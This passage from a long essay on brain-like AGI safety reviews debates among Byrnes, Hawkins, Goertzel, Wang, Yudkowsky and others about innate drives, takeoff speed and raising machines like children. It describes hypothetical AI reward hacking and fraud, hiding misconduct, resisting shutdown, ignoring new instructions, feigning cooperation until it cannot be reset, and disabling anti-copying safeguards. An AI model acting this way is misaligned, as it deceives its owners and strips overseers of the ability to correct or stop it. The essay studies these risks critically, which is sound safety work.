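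Other drives are found in people but aren't necessary for intelligence. They include hunger, disgust, awe and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. Byrnes argues that people can differ greatly in these drives and still have general intelligence. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood science, language and other people, and who could carry out elaborate plans. They could also answer questions about what is honourable, but the answers didn't motivate them. A machine that could do everything such a person can do would count as AGI. This argument rests on familiar cases, and Byrnes thinks that even sociopaths have some social instincts, so it doesn't show that a mind with none would work. But it does make it hard to argue that intelligence alone produces ordinary human decency. Nobody yet understands how the brain produces these instincts well enough to copy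 them.

Finally, engineers can invent drives that no animal has had. They might reward a machine for designing a better solar cell or for making a company richer. In principle they could also invent drives that would make a machine very safe, such as a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants, but Byrnes says no one knows how to write that one.

He forecasts that developers will copy the learning subsystem, add the few drives that intelligence requires, and then invent others to suit their purposes. He expects social instincts to come last or not at all, because a machine can do well on benchmarks and make money without them. Neuroscience can't establish this, because it is a prediction about how researchers will behave, and developers could choose a different order. But the forecast requires only that they keep rewarding machines for the results they want, which would be much less strange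 than copying the neocortex and adding nothing.

### The machine that raises a bank balance

Byrnes explains the danger of invented drives with a machine whose job is to increase the balance of a bank account. He says that a machine learning researcher forced to build one would obviously use the balance as the reward. The simplest version scores each step by how much the balance has risen since the previous step, so the total reward over any period is the final balance minus the starting balance.

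This would probably work well at first. A machine that knows little about the world can raise the balance only in the ways its owner has in mind, such as finding customers or cutting waste. The owner sees the account grow and gives the machine more to do. At this stage, the same actions increase the reward and fulfil the owner's wishes, so the machine's behaviour would not reveal that the two differ.

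They stop matching once the machine can find other ways to raise *B*. Suppose it takes out a loan of $1 million. The reward function records a gain of $1 million, though the owner now owes that amount and is no richer. A careful engineer might think to subtract debts from the reward, but that wouldn't prevent the machine from breaking into the bank's website and changing the figure. Each repair covers a trick that somebody has already thought of, and it is hard to write a reward that leaves no such gaps.

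In the last stage, the machine understands its own situation well enough to predict that if the owner discovers the fraud, he will undo it and switch the machine off, and the balance will fall. Hiding the fraud and preventing the owner from switching the machine off therefore both raise the expected balance. All of this follows from the one drive its makers installed and a good model of the world, even though no one gave the machine a desire to live or a dislike of people.

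The bank example is a thought experiment, and a real machine might have several conflicting drives or get caught at an early, clumsy attempt. But the example does show a gap in Hawkins's reasoning. He asked Fridman whether a smart car would wake up one day and announce that it was tired of driving, and he was surely right that it wouldn't. The machine in the bank example doesn't tire of its task either. It causes harm because it keeps pursuing the task in ways its owner would have forbidden.

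### Where goals enter the Thousand Brains software

The software that grew out of Hawkins's own research already contains goals. In the design that Clay and colleagues describe, each learning module, the unit modelled on a cortical column, can send out a "goal state". A goal state describes how things should be, such as the position and direction of a sensor, but not how to reach that state. Other parts of the system turn it into movements.

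So far these goals are very modest, because the project has mostly tested the software on recognising objects. If the object being touched could be either a mug or a can of soup, a module can calculate where the two would differ most, such as where a handle would be, and set a goal of moving the sensor there. The goal serves only to identify the object and disappears once that is done.

The project intends to use the same mechanism to change things in the world. The Thousand Brains Project's *decompose goals into subgoals communicate*, a page of the software's documentation, gives the example of laying a dinner table. A module that models dinner tables receives the goal of having the table ready for a meal. It detects that a fork is in the wrong place and sends a goal for the fork's position to the module that models forks. That module stores the fork's shape and can send goals to the system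 that controls movement.

The project plans to spread this ability across its learning modules rather than put it in one special region. According to a reply in the project's forum discussion *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, every module has its own goal-state generator. The reply speculates that this generator might correspond to layer 5 of a cortical column. Making coffee would use, in turn, the modules for planning a day, the layout of the kitchen, coffee machines and power buttons.

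This partly supports Hawkins's view. A module that models forks has no lasting goals about forks, and the goals it does have come from elsewhere. Clay and colleagues trace a task such as making coffee back to an innate requirement at the top of the system, which the cortical modules only break down into steps. They also say that future versions will certainly use reinforcement learning. The highest goals and the rewards would therefore come from outside the copied cortex, as the two-subsystem picture implies.

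But the design also makes the cortex much more active than a map, because it can detect that a fork is out of place and arrange for someone to move it. The copied cortex would have the mechanism for breaking a large goal into smaller ones, and instrumental convergence is a claim about those smaller goals. The system could come to avoid being switched off for the same reason it has the fork moved, as a step towards something else. Monty is nowhere near able to reason about this, but leaving out the old brain would not stop a much more capable successor from working out that it needed to keep running to finish a job.

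### Why a machine might refuse to stop

Hawkins has considered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this objection. In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that a machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it is switched off. Hawkins discussed the book at a Numenta research meeting in 2020 and found the warning hard to believe. He said that he too might pursue something aggressively, but would agree to stop if somebody asked him to. He couldn't see why a machine would ignore a new objective and carry on with the old one.

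His colleagues saw difficulties with the simplest remedies. Subutai Ahmad thought a machine that obeyed anyone who spoke to it would be very dangerous. Another colleague suggested that the machine propose each action and wait for a person's approval.

Hawkins had summarised Russell's view as the claim that a machine would always resist, and Byrnes, in a reply to the discussion, agreed with Hawkins that this claim was too strong. To resist, a machine would need foresight, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to reason across many subjects. Some objectives, such as doing what the overseer wants, would also give it a reason to respect an off switch. Byrnes agreed too that a machine which had received a new objective would follow it, but he placed the danger slightly earlier, when the machine still has the old objective and can see the change coming. He compared it to a novelist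 halfway through a masterpiece who learns that surgeons are about to remove her desire to write. She might well try to stop them, even though she would be content afterwards.

The reason is clearer if we picture the cortex as proposing plans and the old brain as judging them. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it sees its owner coming to ask for tea. Its cortex predicts that after hearing the request, the robot will want to fetch tea and will leave the coffee where it is. The old brain still scores plans by whether they end with coffee, so this future scores badly. If the cortex then proposes switching off the microphone, the old brain approves, and the robot ignores its second instruction even though nobody designed it to.

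Others who followed Numenta's work thought the example described a stupid machine. One argued that a system with a broad enough model of the world would have many goals at once and would never trample a baby on its way to the coffee. Byrnes answered that a broad model is also useful for pursuing a single goal, just as someone obsessed with understanding the brain may end up learning about venture capital and nutrition. He added that Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a single goal, because people with many conflicting goals still plan far ahead for the ones they hold most strongly. He liked the idea of asking a person to approve each action, but said he didn't know how to write a system whose proposals would be reliably honest and complete.

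In *A Thousand Brains*, published the year after, Hawkins kept his position and added a second reason. He wrote that engineers have to make a deliberate effort to give a machine motives, and asked why they would design one that accepted a first request and ignored all later ones. He also thought that the machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport to stop people from intervening, and that society avoids giving anyone such power. That argument is about security and would apply to a machine of any design. It also overstates how much control a machine would need. Hawkins himself warned about engineered viruses, and a machine that could get one made wouldn't need to control the world's factories.

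The safeguards that Hawkins compares to automatic brakes have a related weakness. A car's brakes work because the car has no goal of getting round them. Byrnes thinks a simple program that blocks a machine from copying itself would be well worth having while the machine is immature and might do damage by accident. But a more intelligent machine with a reason to copy itself could look for ways to disable the program, so the program would be dependable only if the machine also had the goal of keeping it working.

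### A cortex used only as a tool

Hawkins's argument would be much stronger if people built only the cortex. He described such a machine to Fridman as one that learns what people tell it to learn and answers their questions. It could be very useful without acting in the world. For example, it might explain why an experiment failed or how a disease spreads, and a person would decide what to do about it. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that perhaps the plan *should* be to build a cortex more or less by itself, with written instructions in place of a brainstem.

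Byrnes takes this idea seriously and was attracted to a similar one for a month or two. He lost enthusiasm for several reasons. He came to think a system that only learns to predict was less certain to be safe than he had assumed. He also expected people to be dissatisfied with such a system, because they want robots that do the work. And he doubted that pure prediction could produce a machine good enough at hard problems that nobody would need a more powerful one.

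Byrnes's doubt about ability comes from his view that the cortex keeps ideas that predict well and discards those that predict badly. But predictions such as "I will now move my arm" or "I will now break this problem into parts" come true whenever the system acts on them, so their accuracy can't show whether the action was a good idea. Byrnes argues that a system needs a reward, a signal of success besides accuracy, to learn which lines of thought are worth following. Answers that jump to mind don't require a reward, and he accepted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could produce them from prediction alone.

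He offered this as a reason for scepticism but said he wouldn't want to discourage people from working on the idea. Language models give the idea some support, because they learn by predicting text in which people solve problems, and can pick up good habits of thought along with facts. A copied cortex that began with no knowledge would have no such examples until it had learned to read, so it might need rewards earlier, and for more of its learning, than a language model does.

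Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would like a system that could read the internet and help him understand the world, but also smarter cars, robots that care for people, and perhaps ten thousand machine engineers preparing Mars for human settlement. Only the first could remain strictly a tool. Even then, its owner could ask it every few seconds what to do next to increase their bank balance, and connect another program to carry out the answers.

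## Does starting as a baby leave time to correct mistakes?

People who want a useful machine have to give it goals, and some will choose the wrong ones. In Byrnes's example of a machine told to raise a bank balance, the owner notices nothing wrong until the machine is clever enough to cheat. He would have a much better chance of correcting it in time if the machine took years to grow up and first tried fraud before it had the skill to succeed.

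### The argument for a slow start

Bieger and colleagues made this case in 2015. They were academics, two at Reykjavik University and one at Temple University, but they shared the founders' outlook. They wanted to build AGI, and they were answering people who wanted the research slowed or stopped until theorists could guarantee its safety. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Any practical AGI will start out ignorant and weak, because nobody could write in by hand everything that even a child knows.
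- To threaten humanity, it would need far more knowledge, skill, hardware or better software, and it can't get these instantly.
- Its keepers can watch it grow. They should find it fairly easy to notice if it starts improving itself radically, collecting computing power or learning about warfare.
- No single step leads from harmless to deadly.
- People can therefore intervene. They can let the machine develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to improve the design.

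Bieger and colleagues argue that a baby AI could neither charm its guards into releasing it nor pretend to be stupider than it was, as critics of confinement often say a powerful AI would. At that stage, its keepers could confine it, raise it in a virtual world or reset it. The researchers see particular danger once the machine can both read and use the internet, because it could then acquire vast knowledge very quickly.

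This argument is reasonable for a machine that starts as a baby, but the paper also claims that any practical AGI will "unavoidably" start that way, which now looks wrong. A language model has already been trained on adult reading material by the time people first talk to it, so it has no childhood in which a teacher could get to know it. The argument therefore applies to developmental designs rather than to AGI in general.

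### What good behaviour in a weak machine is worth

Bieger and colleagues write that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it doesn't have. They intend this as reassurance, but it also makes a baby machine's good behaviour weak evidence about its motives, since the machine may simply lack the skills to misbehave, such as the ability to forge a signature.

Once a machine can predict how its teachers will react, it may also have a reason to hide what it wants. Byrnes compares this to a military coup. Plotters usually wait until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and working up to a serious one. If a machine wanted something its owners would forbid, and knew they could reset it, its best plan would be to cooperate until they could no longer reset it.

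Bieger and colleagues thought a machine like this would judge rebellion too risky. It would know that it makes mistakes and that a failed attempt might lead to its destruction. Even looking up information about rebellion could give it away, and it couldn't be sure that no stronger AI was waiting for the same chance. These are good reasons for a weak machine not to rebel, but they don't change its goals, and most of them apply less as the machine gets stronger.

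The teachers need a period when the machine is capable enough to reveal bad motives but not yet good at concealing them. Such a period may well exist. Children tell clumsy lies long before they have an adult's abilities, and if machines develop in the same order, an attentive teacher could catch the first attempts. The teacher would then have to respond carefully, because punishing only the lies that get caught may teach the machine to lie better.

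Even accurate test results can go out of date. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would keep changing as it ran, so its operators would have to pause it repeatedly to re-examine it. A careless competitor that let its own AGI run at full speed might overtake them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) adds that tests of ability have the same problem, since an AGI might fail to understand something during the test and figure it out later.

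Bieger and colleagues accept much of this. They say nobody can predict how a learning system will behave in a complex world over the medium or long term, even with its full source code, and conclude that people must build such systems and observe them. But if later experience can change the machine so much, observing its childhood can't establish how it will behave as an adult either. Its keepers would have to continue watching it and retain the power to intervene for as long as it kept learning.

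### Twenty years in a week

Human parents have time to correct mistakes because children grow slowly. A machine that gained experience a thousand times as fast as a person would get through twenty years' worth in about a week, and one that was a hundred times as fast would take about 73 days. If a teacher left the faster machine running over a weekend, it would gain more than five years of experience without supervision.

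In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could go from no knowledge to the level of a human adult in "maybe a couple weeks", about 500 times faster than a person does. He expects the speed-up to come partly from faster computation and partly from doing many things at once.

A good reply is that much of the world can't be hurried, including seedlings, chemical reactions and people. A machine thinking a thousand times as fast as its teacher would experience each second of speech as a wait of almost seventeen minutes. If a good upbringing needs human company, people will set the pace, and the machine's childhood might last for years after all.

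Simulation weakens this reply. A machine can practise with a virtual body as fast as the computer allows, and it can read without waiting for anyone. Byrnes also suggests that ten copies of a machine could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developers could then merge what the copies had learned. He thinks the machine would learn nearly as much this way as from ten hours of conversation in a row. This is a guess about software that doesn't exist yet, and merging ten sets of memories may be harder than he supposes.

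The builders choose how much to hurry. Byrnes asks why anyone would spend a year on training when they could spend a few months making the software faster and then finish much sooner. Having time to inspect the machine would be a good reason, but it may not persuade a company that is behind its rivals.

Copying is a further problem, because only the first machine needs a childhood. Its owner can then copy the trained system onto as many computers as can run it, and each copy starts work as an adult, with any faults the teachers missed.

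*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, imagines 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Byrnes calculates in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that they would do about 1.6 million years' worth of human research in a month (330,000 × 57 ÷ 12). The inputs are fictional and the scenario is about language models, but the same multiplication would apply to a brain-like machine once it was cheap enough to copy.

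Developers can also copy the machine, which parents can't do with a child. They can save a copy at each stage and go back to it if something goes wrong, and they can test a copy in ways they wouldn't risk with the original.

### Early failures in OmegaClaw

Ben Goertzel's group has already used copies in this way. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel described OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that combines a language model with a long-term memory of what it has done and why. If a user suggests an improvement, the agent can rewrite its own code during the conversation.

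The agent often does this well enough to be interesting, but Goertzel said it had sometimes completely misread what a user wanted and done "the wrong dumb thing", and had occasionally changed its own code so badly that it disabled itself. The team used to let the agent try changes directly on its main system, but now the agent makes a clone and tries them there first.

This supports the view that developers can learn from early failures. The system was too weak to do much harm, its failures were easy to see, and its developers adopted a safer procedure. However, the clone's main purpose is to check that a change won't stop the agent from working. A change that left the agent working but altered what it was trying to do could easily pass. Goertzel's team also hadn't yet given OmegaClaw a sophisticated goal system. He expected to add one by the end of the summer and to start studying in the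 autumn how well it kept the agent aligned. The failures he described mostly happened because the system tried to help but wasn't competent enough, so they provide little evidence of how a competent system would behave.

Goertzel also found that internet access was a large part of what made OmegaClaw interesting. When the agent needs a new premise for its reasoning, it can find one online. He said that a comparable system in a box with limited data was "just not as interesting".

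In "Safe Baby AGI", Bieger and colleagues proposed withholding reading and internet access from a young machine. OmegaClaw had both almost from the start, which is awkward for that plan. Goertzel can reasonably say that an agent this weak doesn't need to be confined. But his reason for connecting it will also apply to more capable versions, and he is among the developers who take the idea of raising an AGI most seriously.

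Goertzel also acknowledged a gap in the theory. His argument that a compassionate superintelligence would stay compassionate relies, roughly, on the machine having the resources to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't make the argument work for the period he considers most dangerous, when a machine has only just reached human level and would find it much harder to model itself.

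That period could also be very short. The only reason Goertzel gave for expecting it to last months rather than a week was that the AGI might be "a little tentative" about altering its own machinery. If so, the time for corrections would depend on the machine's caution, which its keepers might have little control over.

### How suddenly a brain-like method could arrive

Bieger and colleagues wrote that even the most grandiose predictions didn't involve an AI going from relatively harmless to existentially threatening in a single step. Byrnes has since come close to predicting this. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like method does anything impressive that language models can't, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. By this he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses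 the research would take two years at most. At the lower end, a single training run might go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.

Byrnes also thinks training could be very cheap. He expects it to need about a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²². One reader of the essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly a human brain's lifetime total, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, 2 × 10²² operations would cost around $13,000. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough, though training could take many months, and he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead.

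If he is right, the premise that people can watch the machine grow is doubtful. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train one, and a government that inspected every large data centre could still miss them. Developers wouldn't need to sell early versions to pay for computers, so the public might never see the machine in its early stages. The people in the laboratory could watch it, but they would need to know in advance what to look for.

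Byrnes's main reason is that the brain shows such a method is possible. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and people with essentially the same brain design went from farming to building rockets. He takes this as evidence for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Once researchers understood its outline, they could find the remaining details in the vast neuroscience literature. They could also immediately improve on the brain by adding neurons, running it faster or making copies.

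Byrnes gives another reason for expecting the change to be sudden. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gives them a lot of ability quickly but, in his view, also limits them. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in reaching human level this way. For a long time, language models would do everything the system could do at least as well, and most of the difficult work would be finished before its abilities impressed anyone.

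Many readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a weak and wasteful version of the method would come before the efficient one. He expected that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster of computers would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. He didn't accept that a simple core implies quick progress. A thirty-page guide could explain much of how language models work, he wrote, yet they took many years to develop.

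Greenblatt also thought that developers would mix imitation into a brain-like system to make it useful sooner. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which Alice, a clever woman, hears Bob say something she doesn't understand. Normally she would ask what he meant. A module in her brain that made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up would probably get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answered that this wasn't what he had in mind, and that developers only need to find some way to get value from human data, without having to copy how the brain does it.

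The go example doesn't clearly favour Byrnes either. Greenblatt pointed out that go programs took many years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best. He estimated from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player took perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation. A company with a large data centre may be able to close that gap quickly, but somebody with a single graphics card can't.

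Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers who found some of those parts should therefore get a partly capable machine. A third reader replied that engineers might find the parts in a different order. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder ones, but a modern engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

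Greenblatt put the chance of Byrnes's most extreme scenario at about 3 percent. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress at between 10 and 20 percent.

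The history of language models supports Greenblatt, since people used and studied weaker versions for years. Byrnes can answer that imitation made those versions useful, and no brain-like system is advanced enough yet to test this. But he also predicted that language models would remain a convenience for researchers, like Google or a programming tool, which has become hard to believe.

So Byrnes's scenario is possible but probably not the most likely one. But even the slower forecasts don't leave much time. Greenblatt expected the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade. Most of that range is far shorter than a human childhood, and in that time people would have to find the faults, agree on what they meant and fix them while competitors carried on.

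### Whether safety work can wait

Byrnes wrote a long reply to Dileep George's view that people will notice problems and adapt as AI develops. In it he answered several opinions George might hold about an AGI's motives. One was that the way to give a machine good motives may become obvious once researchers know how its learning method works.

Byrnes thinks this gets the order wrong. George studies the cortex, which in Byrnes's view isn't where human motives come from. Researchers could understand exactly how the cortex learns and still have no idea which innate drives to give a machine. He would like George and others with similar talents to solve the problem of innate drives before returning to the cortex. He argues that enough is already known about the brain's general plan for them to start now.

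Byrnes also doubts that people will notice in time. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI, yet few neuroscientists or AI researchers follow his papers, and politicians don't. Byrnes expects most people to ignore the new methods until they do something spectacular, which might happen a couple of years before they become dangerous or might leave no time at all. People may also misread early problems, as commentators did in early 2020 when they dismissed Covid deaths because flu had killed more people, even though Covid deaths were growing along a predictable curve.

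There is a serious case for waiting, however. Bieger and colleagues argued that any proposal for making AGI safe rests on "weak conjecture" until somebody has a running AGI to study. Goertzel came to a similar view. He told Shapira that he would have preferred to solve the problem by theory, but that the theory had too little bearing on systems small enough to build. Safety research on the wrong design could prove useless. Byrnes's work faces this risk too, since he assumes that AGI will have a reward function much like the brain's innate drives.

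How much this matters depends partly on how soon brain-like AGI is likely to arrive. Byrnes tentatively guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, and he held to this forecast as language models improved. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* went to him after finding Anthropic's coding agent surprisingly capable and friendly, but Byrnes still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different.

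In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates when the next AI breakthrough will come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the rule gives a chance of *t* ÷ (*a* + *t*) that the next will come within *t* years. Language models based on the current design are about nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. The rule doesn't account for what researchers are doing, and the next breakthrough might not be brain-like. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that there are decades to spare.

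Experiments on early machines would help, and Byrnes doesn't deny it, but he worries that some of the work may take longer than any machine's childhood. For example, one possible way to give a machine human-like motives might require a complete wiring map of a human brain, which he thinks is probably decades away. If researchers need the map, they would have to start on it long before they had a baby machine to study.

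## Would a machine raised like a child take on human values?

A long childhood would make a machine safer only if teaching can shape what it cares about as well as what it can do. People who want to raise an AGI like a child point out that such teaching more or less works on children. Most grow up reasonably decent, even though nobody has written down a full list of human values for them to learn.

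The argument has a strong form and a conditional form. In the strong form, upbringing alone is enough, so any machine able to learn would come to share the values of a loving home. In the conditional form, upbringing works if the machine's builders designed it to respond to upbringing. If the strong form were true, safety would be fairly easy to achieve, because people have plenty of practice at raising children. Someone who holds the conditional form still has to explain how to build a mind that responds to kindness as a child does.

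### What Goertzel and Wang expect from upbringing

In his 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel at first seemed to hold the strong form. When Shapira said it must be hard to put care for people near the centre of an AGI's goals, Goertzel answered that a parent could raise a child to be like an attack dog or to be warm and loving, and that trying for warm and loving often works out well, though it isn't guaranteed to. He thought he had succeeded with his three adult children, and said it was "not that hard".

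Shapira objected that it was hard to tell how much of the children's compassion had been there from the start. Goertzel agreed that the capability for it "is built in", but said that a loving upbringing was also needed to bring it out. The machine he wants to build would likewise need compassionate goals, and the means to try to understand itself and others, before people began to raise it by working with it on things that do some good. His claim is therefore conditional on how the machine is designed, and most of the work he lists comes before the upbringing starts.

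Goertzel has long thought that an AI could learn human values much as a child does. In an essay from the early 2000s, he proposed giving an AI its values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience. Around 2018, in the interview *How to be a good parent to artificial intelligence*, he said that his children had picked up his values by spending time with him, not from being preached at. He said that one son had become a Sufi Muslim, which Goertzel is not, but remained compassionate and scholarly. He thought children picked up values partly because they want to imitate, and said that people would have to give an AI that desire too.

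Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had already tried to work out what a moral education for machines would look like. *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, which they presented at a workshop after the 2008 AGI-08 conference, drew on the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan, who had described how people's moral reasoning changes as they mature. In Kohlberg's account, a young child obeys to avoid punishment, an older one follows the rules of the group, and some adults reason from principles of their own. Goertzel and Bugaj's main hypothesis was that a machine would move through such stages as it learned to combine simulating situations with reasoning under uncertainty. Teaching alone would presumably not get a machine without those abilities past the first stage.

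The same two men argued in an earlier paper, *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, that a machine should see its moral principles practised in its own experience, so people who wanted it to be honest would need to be honest with it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI. They recommended combining ethical teaching suited to the machine's stage of development with stable goals and an engineered capacity to learn ethics.

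Pei Wang, who co-wrote "Safe Baby AGI", relies more heavily on education. He explained why in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a system keeps deriving new goals from its beliefs about how to achieve the old ones, and its beliefs come from experience. Two machines with the same design and initial goals could therefore end up with very different goals. Wang concluded that a friendly AI would mainly be the result of "proper education, not proper design". He compared demanding a safe design to demanding that parents give birth only to babies who will never become criminals.

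Muehlhauser replied that experience would change an advanced AGI's intermediate goals but probably not its final ones, since protecting its final goals from change would help it achieve them. Wang thought it was wrong to assume that the initial goals would always dominate. Human behavior gives Wang's view some support, since someone who takes a job for the money may come to care about the work for its own sake. But people may not have final goals of the kind Muehlhauser had in mind, and neither man had a machine on which to test his view.

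Wang's view is only partly reassuring, because later experience could also undo the teachers' work. Wang accepted that even controlling a machine's experience couldn't guarantee safety, and that a machine with perfectly good goals might still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

Readers of the dialogue argued about whether the comparison with children was reassuring. One said that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. Another answered that children on average become average people, not Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

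### Levers without machinery

Yudkowsky argued against the strong form in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a science-fiction plot he knew only secondhand. The heroes capture an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids. They pry off the lever that controls this ability and take it home, and then their own ship can fly through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

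Yudkowsky thinks that kind but occasionally strict parenting works on a human child because evolution gave the child machinery that responds to it. People overlook this machinery because every child has it. Parenting differs from home to home, so it seems to be the only cause of how a child turns out.

He supports this with an example from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it needs genes for detecting cold and for linking cold to fur growth, as well as genes for the fur itself. He thinks that what children learn from their surroundings likewise depends on how they are built. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages will speak a new language with a proper grammar, though no adult supplied one. But Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers, because no known childhood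 makes people selfless.

Yudkowsky concludes that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would still have that goal after a loving childhood. He also argues that unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness that appears only in response to good parents, so programmers who can't manage unconditional kindness can't manage the other kind either.

This last claim is the weakest part of the essay. Engineers can easily write a program that learns to recognise cats from labelled pictures, but nobody can write one by hand that recognises them without learning. In this case, the program that responds to its surroundings is much easier to make than the one that doesn't. Language models have also absorbed a great deal of human culture without any evolved instincts, which is more than one would expect from Yudkowsky's remark about trying to send a lizard to college.

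But his main point still holds. The program learns about cats because engineers label each picture and write a rule that moves the program towards the right label. A parent's smile can teach a pupil in the same way only if the pupil already finds smiles rewarding. A language model's knowledge of human values doesn't show that it holds them, since the sociopaths Byrnes describes also know what people consider honourable without holding those values.

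So the strong form is wrong as a claim about every machine that can learn. This doesn't refute the conditional form, since Goertzel agrees that the machinery has to come first. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard that machinery would be to build.

In a related argument, Yudkowsky says that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people. Goertzel told Shapira that this may be true but is irrelevant, because nobody will pick a mind at random and people are "seeding a very specific mind" out of their own goals and culture. He compared the argument to a warning that a random child wouldn't love him: "my kids are not random kids. I raised them in a specific way."

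This is a fair answer to an argument based only on the proportion of possible minds that are nasty, because that proportion is weak evidence about the mind somebody will build. But Goertzel's children weren't random minds even before he raised them. As human babies, they already had the machinery that Yudkowsky is talking about. A builder of AGI has to choose that machinery, and choosing a specific mind helps only if the builder knows which one to choose.

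### What a well-behaved pupil may have learned

Suppose that the builders do make a mind that responds to teaching. They still need to find out what it has learned. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, raised this problem after hearing several designers at a 2012 AGI conference propose to raise their machines in human environments. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, he listed four things that might be happening when a young AGI behaves like a good child:

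- It is learning to be friendly.
- It is learning to lie and to hide things.
- It is learning to behave well in the training environment, and will behave completely differently outside it.
- It is forming the wrong concepts, for instance of "human" or "suffering", because it lacks knowledge so obvious to people that nobody thought to teach it.

Parents rarely worry that their child will misunderstand what suffering is, since the child's idea of it is likely to resemble their own. Armstrong thought the designers were applying a theory of children's minds to a machine that might be very alien.

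Goertzel replied in the comments that Armstrong had misunderstood the designers. He expected an OpenCog system to become loving if people taught it to be, and said he based this intuition on his knowledge of how OpenCog works, which differs a good deal from how a human mind works. Armstrong asked him to describe the process without using the word "love", and to say which parts of OpenCog would distinguish the friendly pupil from the other three.

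Goertzel said his team was too busy building the system to formalise such arguments, but he outlined a test. OpenCog stores its goals as explicit objects, with links that record how likely an action is to achieve a goal in a given context. While the system was young and doing simple things, people could read these links to check whether they were consistent with the system learning to be friendly, then watch for drift towards the other three possibilities as it matured. He admitted that the links might be hard to understand in a complex system.

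Another commenter thought such a test would probably catch a young machine that was only pretending, if people could read its code. The commenter considered Armstrong's last two possibilities much harder to rule out. Good behaviour today reveals little about behaviour in very different circumstances, and people can test a machine's concepts only on the cases that occur to them. A teacher might check many times that the machine knows what a sentient being is and never think to ask about a patient with severe brain damage.

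One participant argued that parenting would work only on a mind very close to a human one, because even a small change to the brain can produce a sociopath, whom parents can't reliably teach to care about others. Psychologists have studied how much a child's lack of feeling for others comes from the parents' genes and how much from how the parents behave.

### What adopted children and infants show

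In most families, the people who raise a child also passed on their genes to that child. If cold parents have a cold child, it's hard to know whether genes or upbringing was responsible. Adoption separates the two, because the child inherits genes from one set of parents and grows up with another.

In *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (2016), Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 adoptive families. They recorded whether the biological mother had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, observed how much the adoptive mother used praise and other positive reinforcement with the child at 18 months, and measured the child's callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months. Callous-unemotional behaviour means showing little guilt, empathy or affection, and in small children it is a warning sign of serious antisocial behaviour later.

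Children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, though they had little or no contact with those mothers. They showed less of it when their adoptive mothers gave them more positive reinforcement, and when there was a lot of reinforcement, the biological mother's history made less difference.

The result counts against the view that a good home is all that matters, and it fits the conditional form well. It also suggests that warm parenting can partly make up for a weaker inherited disposition, which is its most encouraging implication for people who hope to raise a machine. However, the children were only two years old, and much can change before adulthood. Their biological mothers had also carried them, so some of what looks inherited might come from pregnancy.

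A larger problem with applying the study to machines is that every child in it had a human brain. The study measured how differences between human brains and between human homes affect behaviour, and even the children at highest risk probably had most of the ordinary social instincts. The results therefore can't show how praise would affect a mind with none of those instincts.

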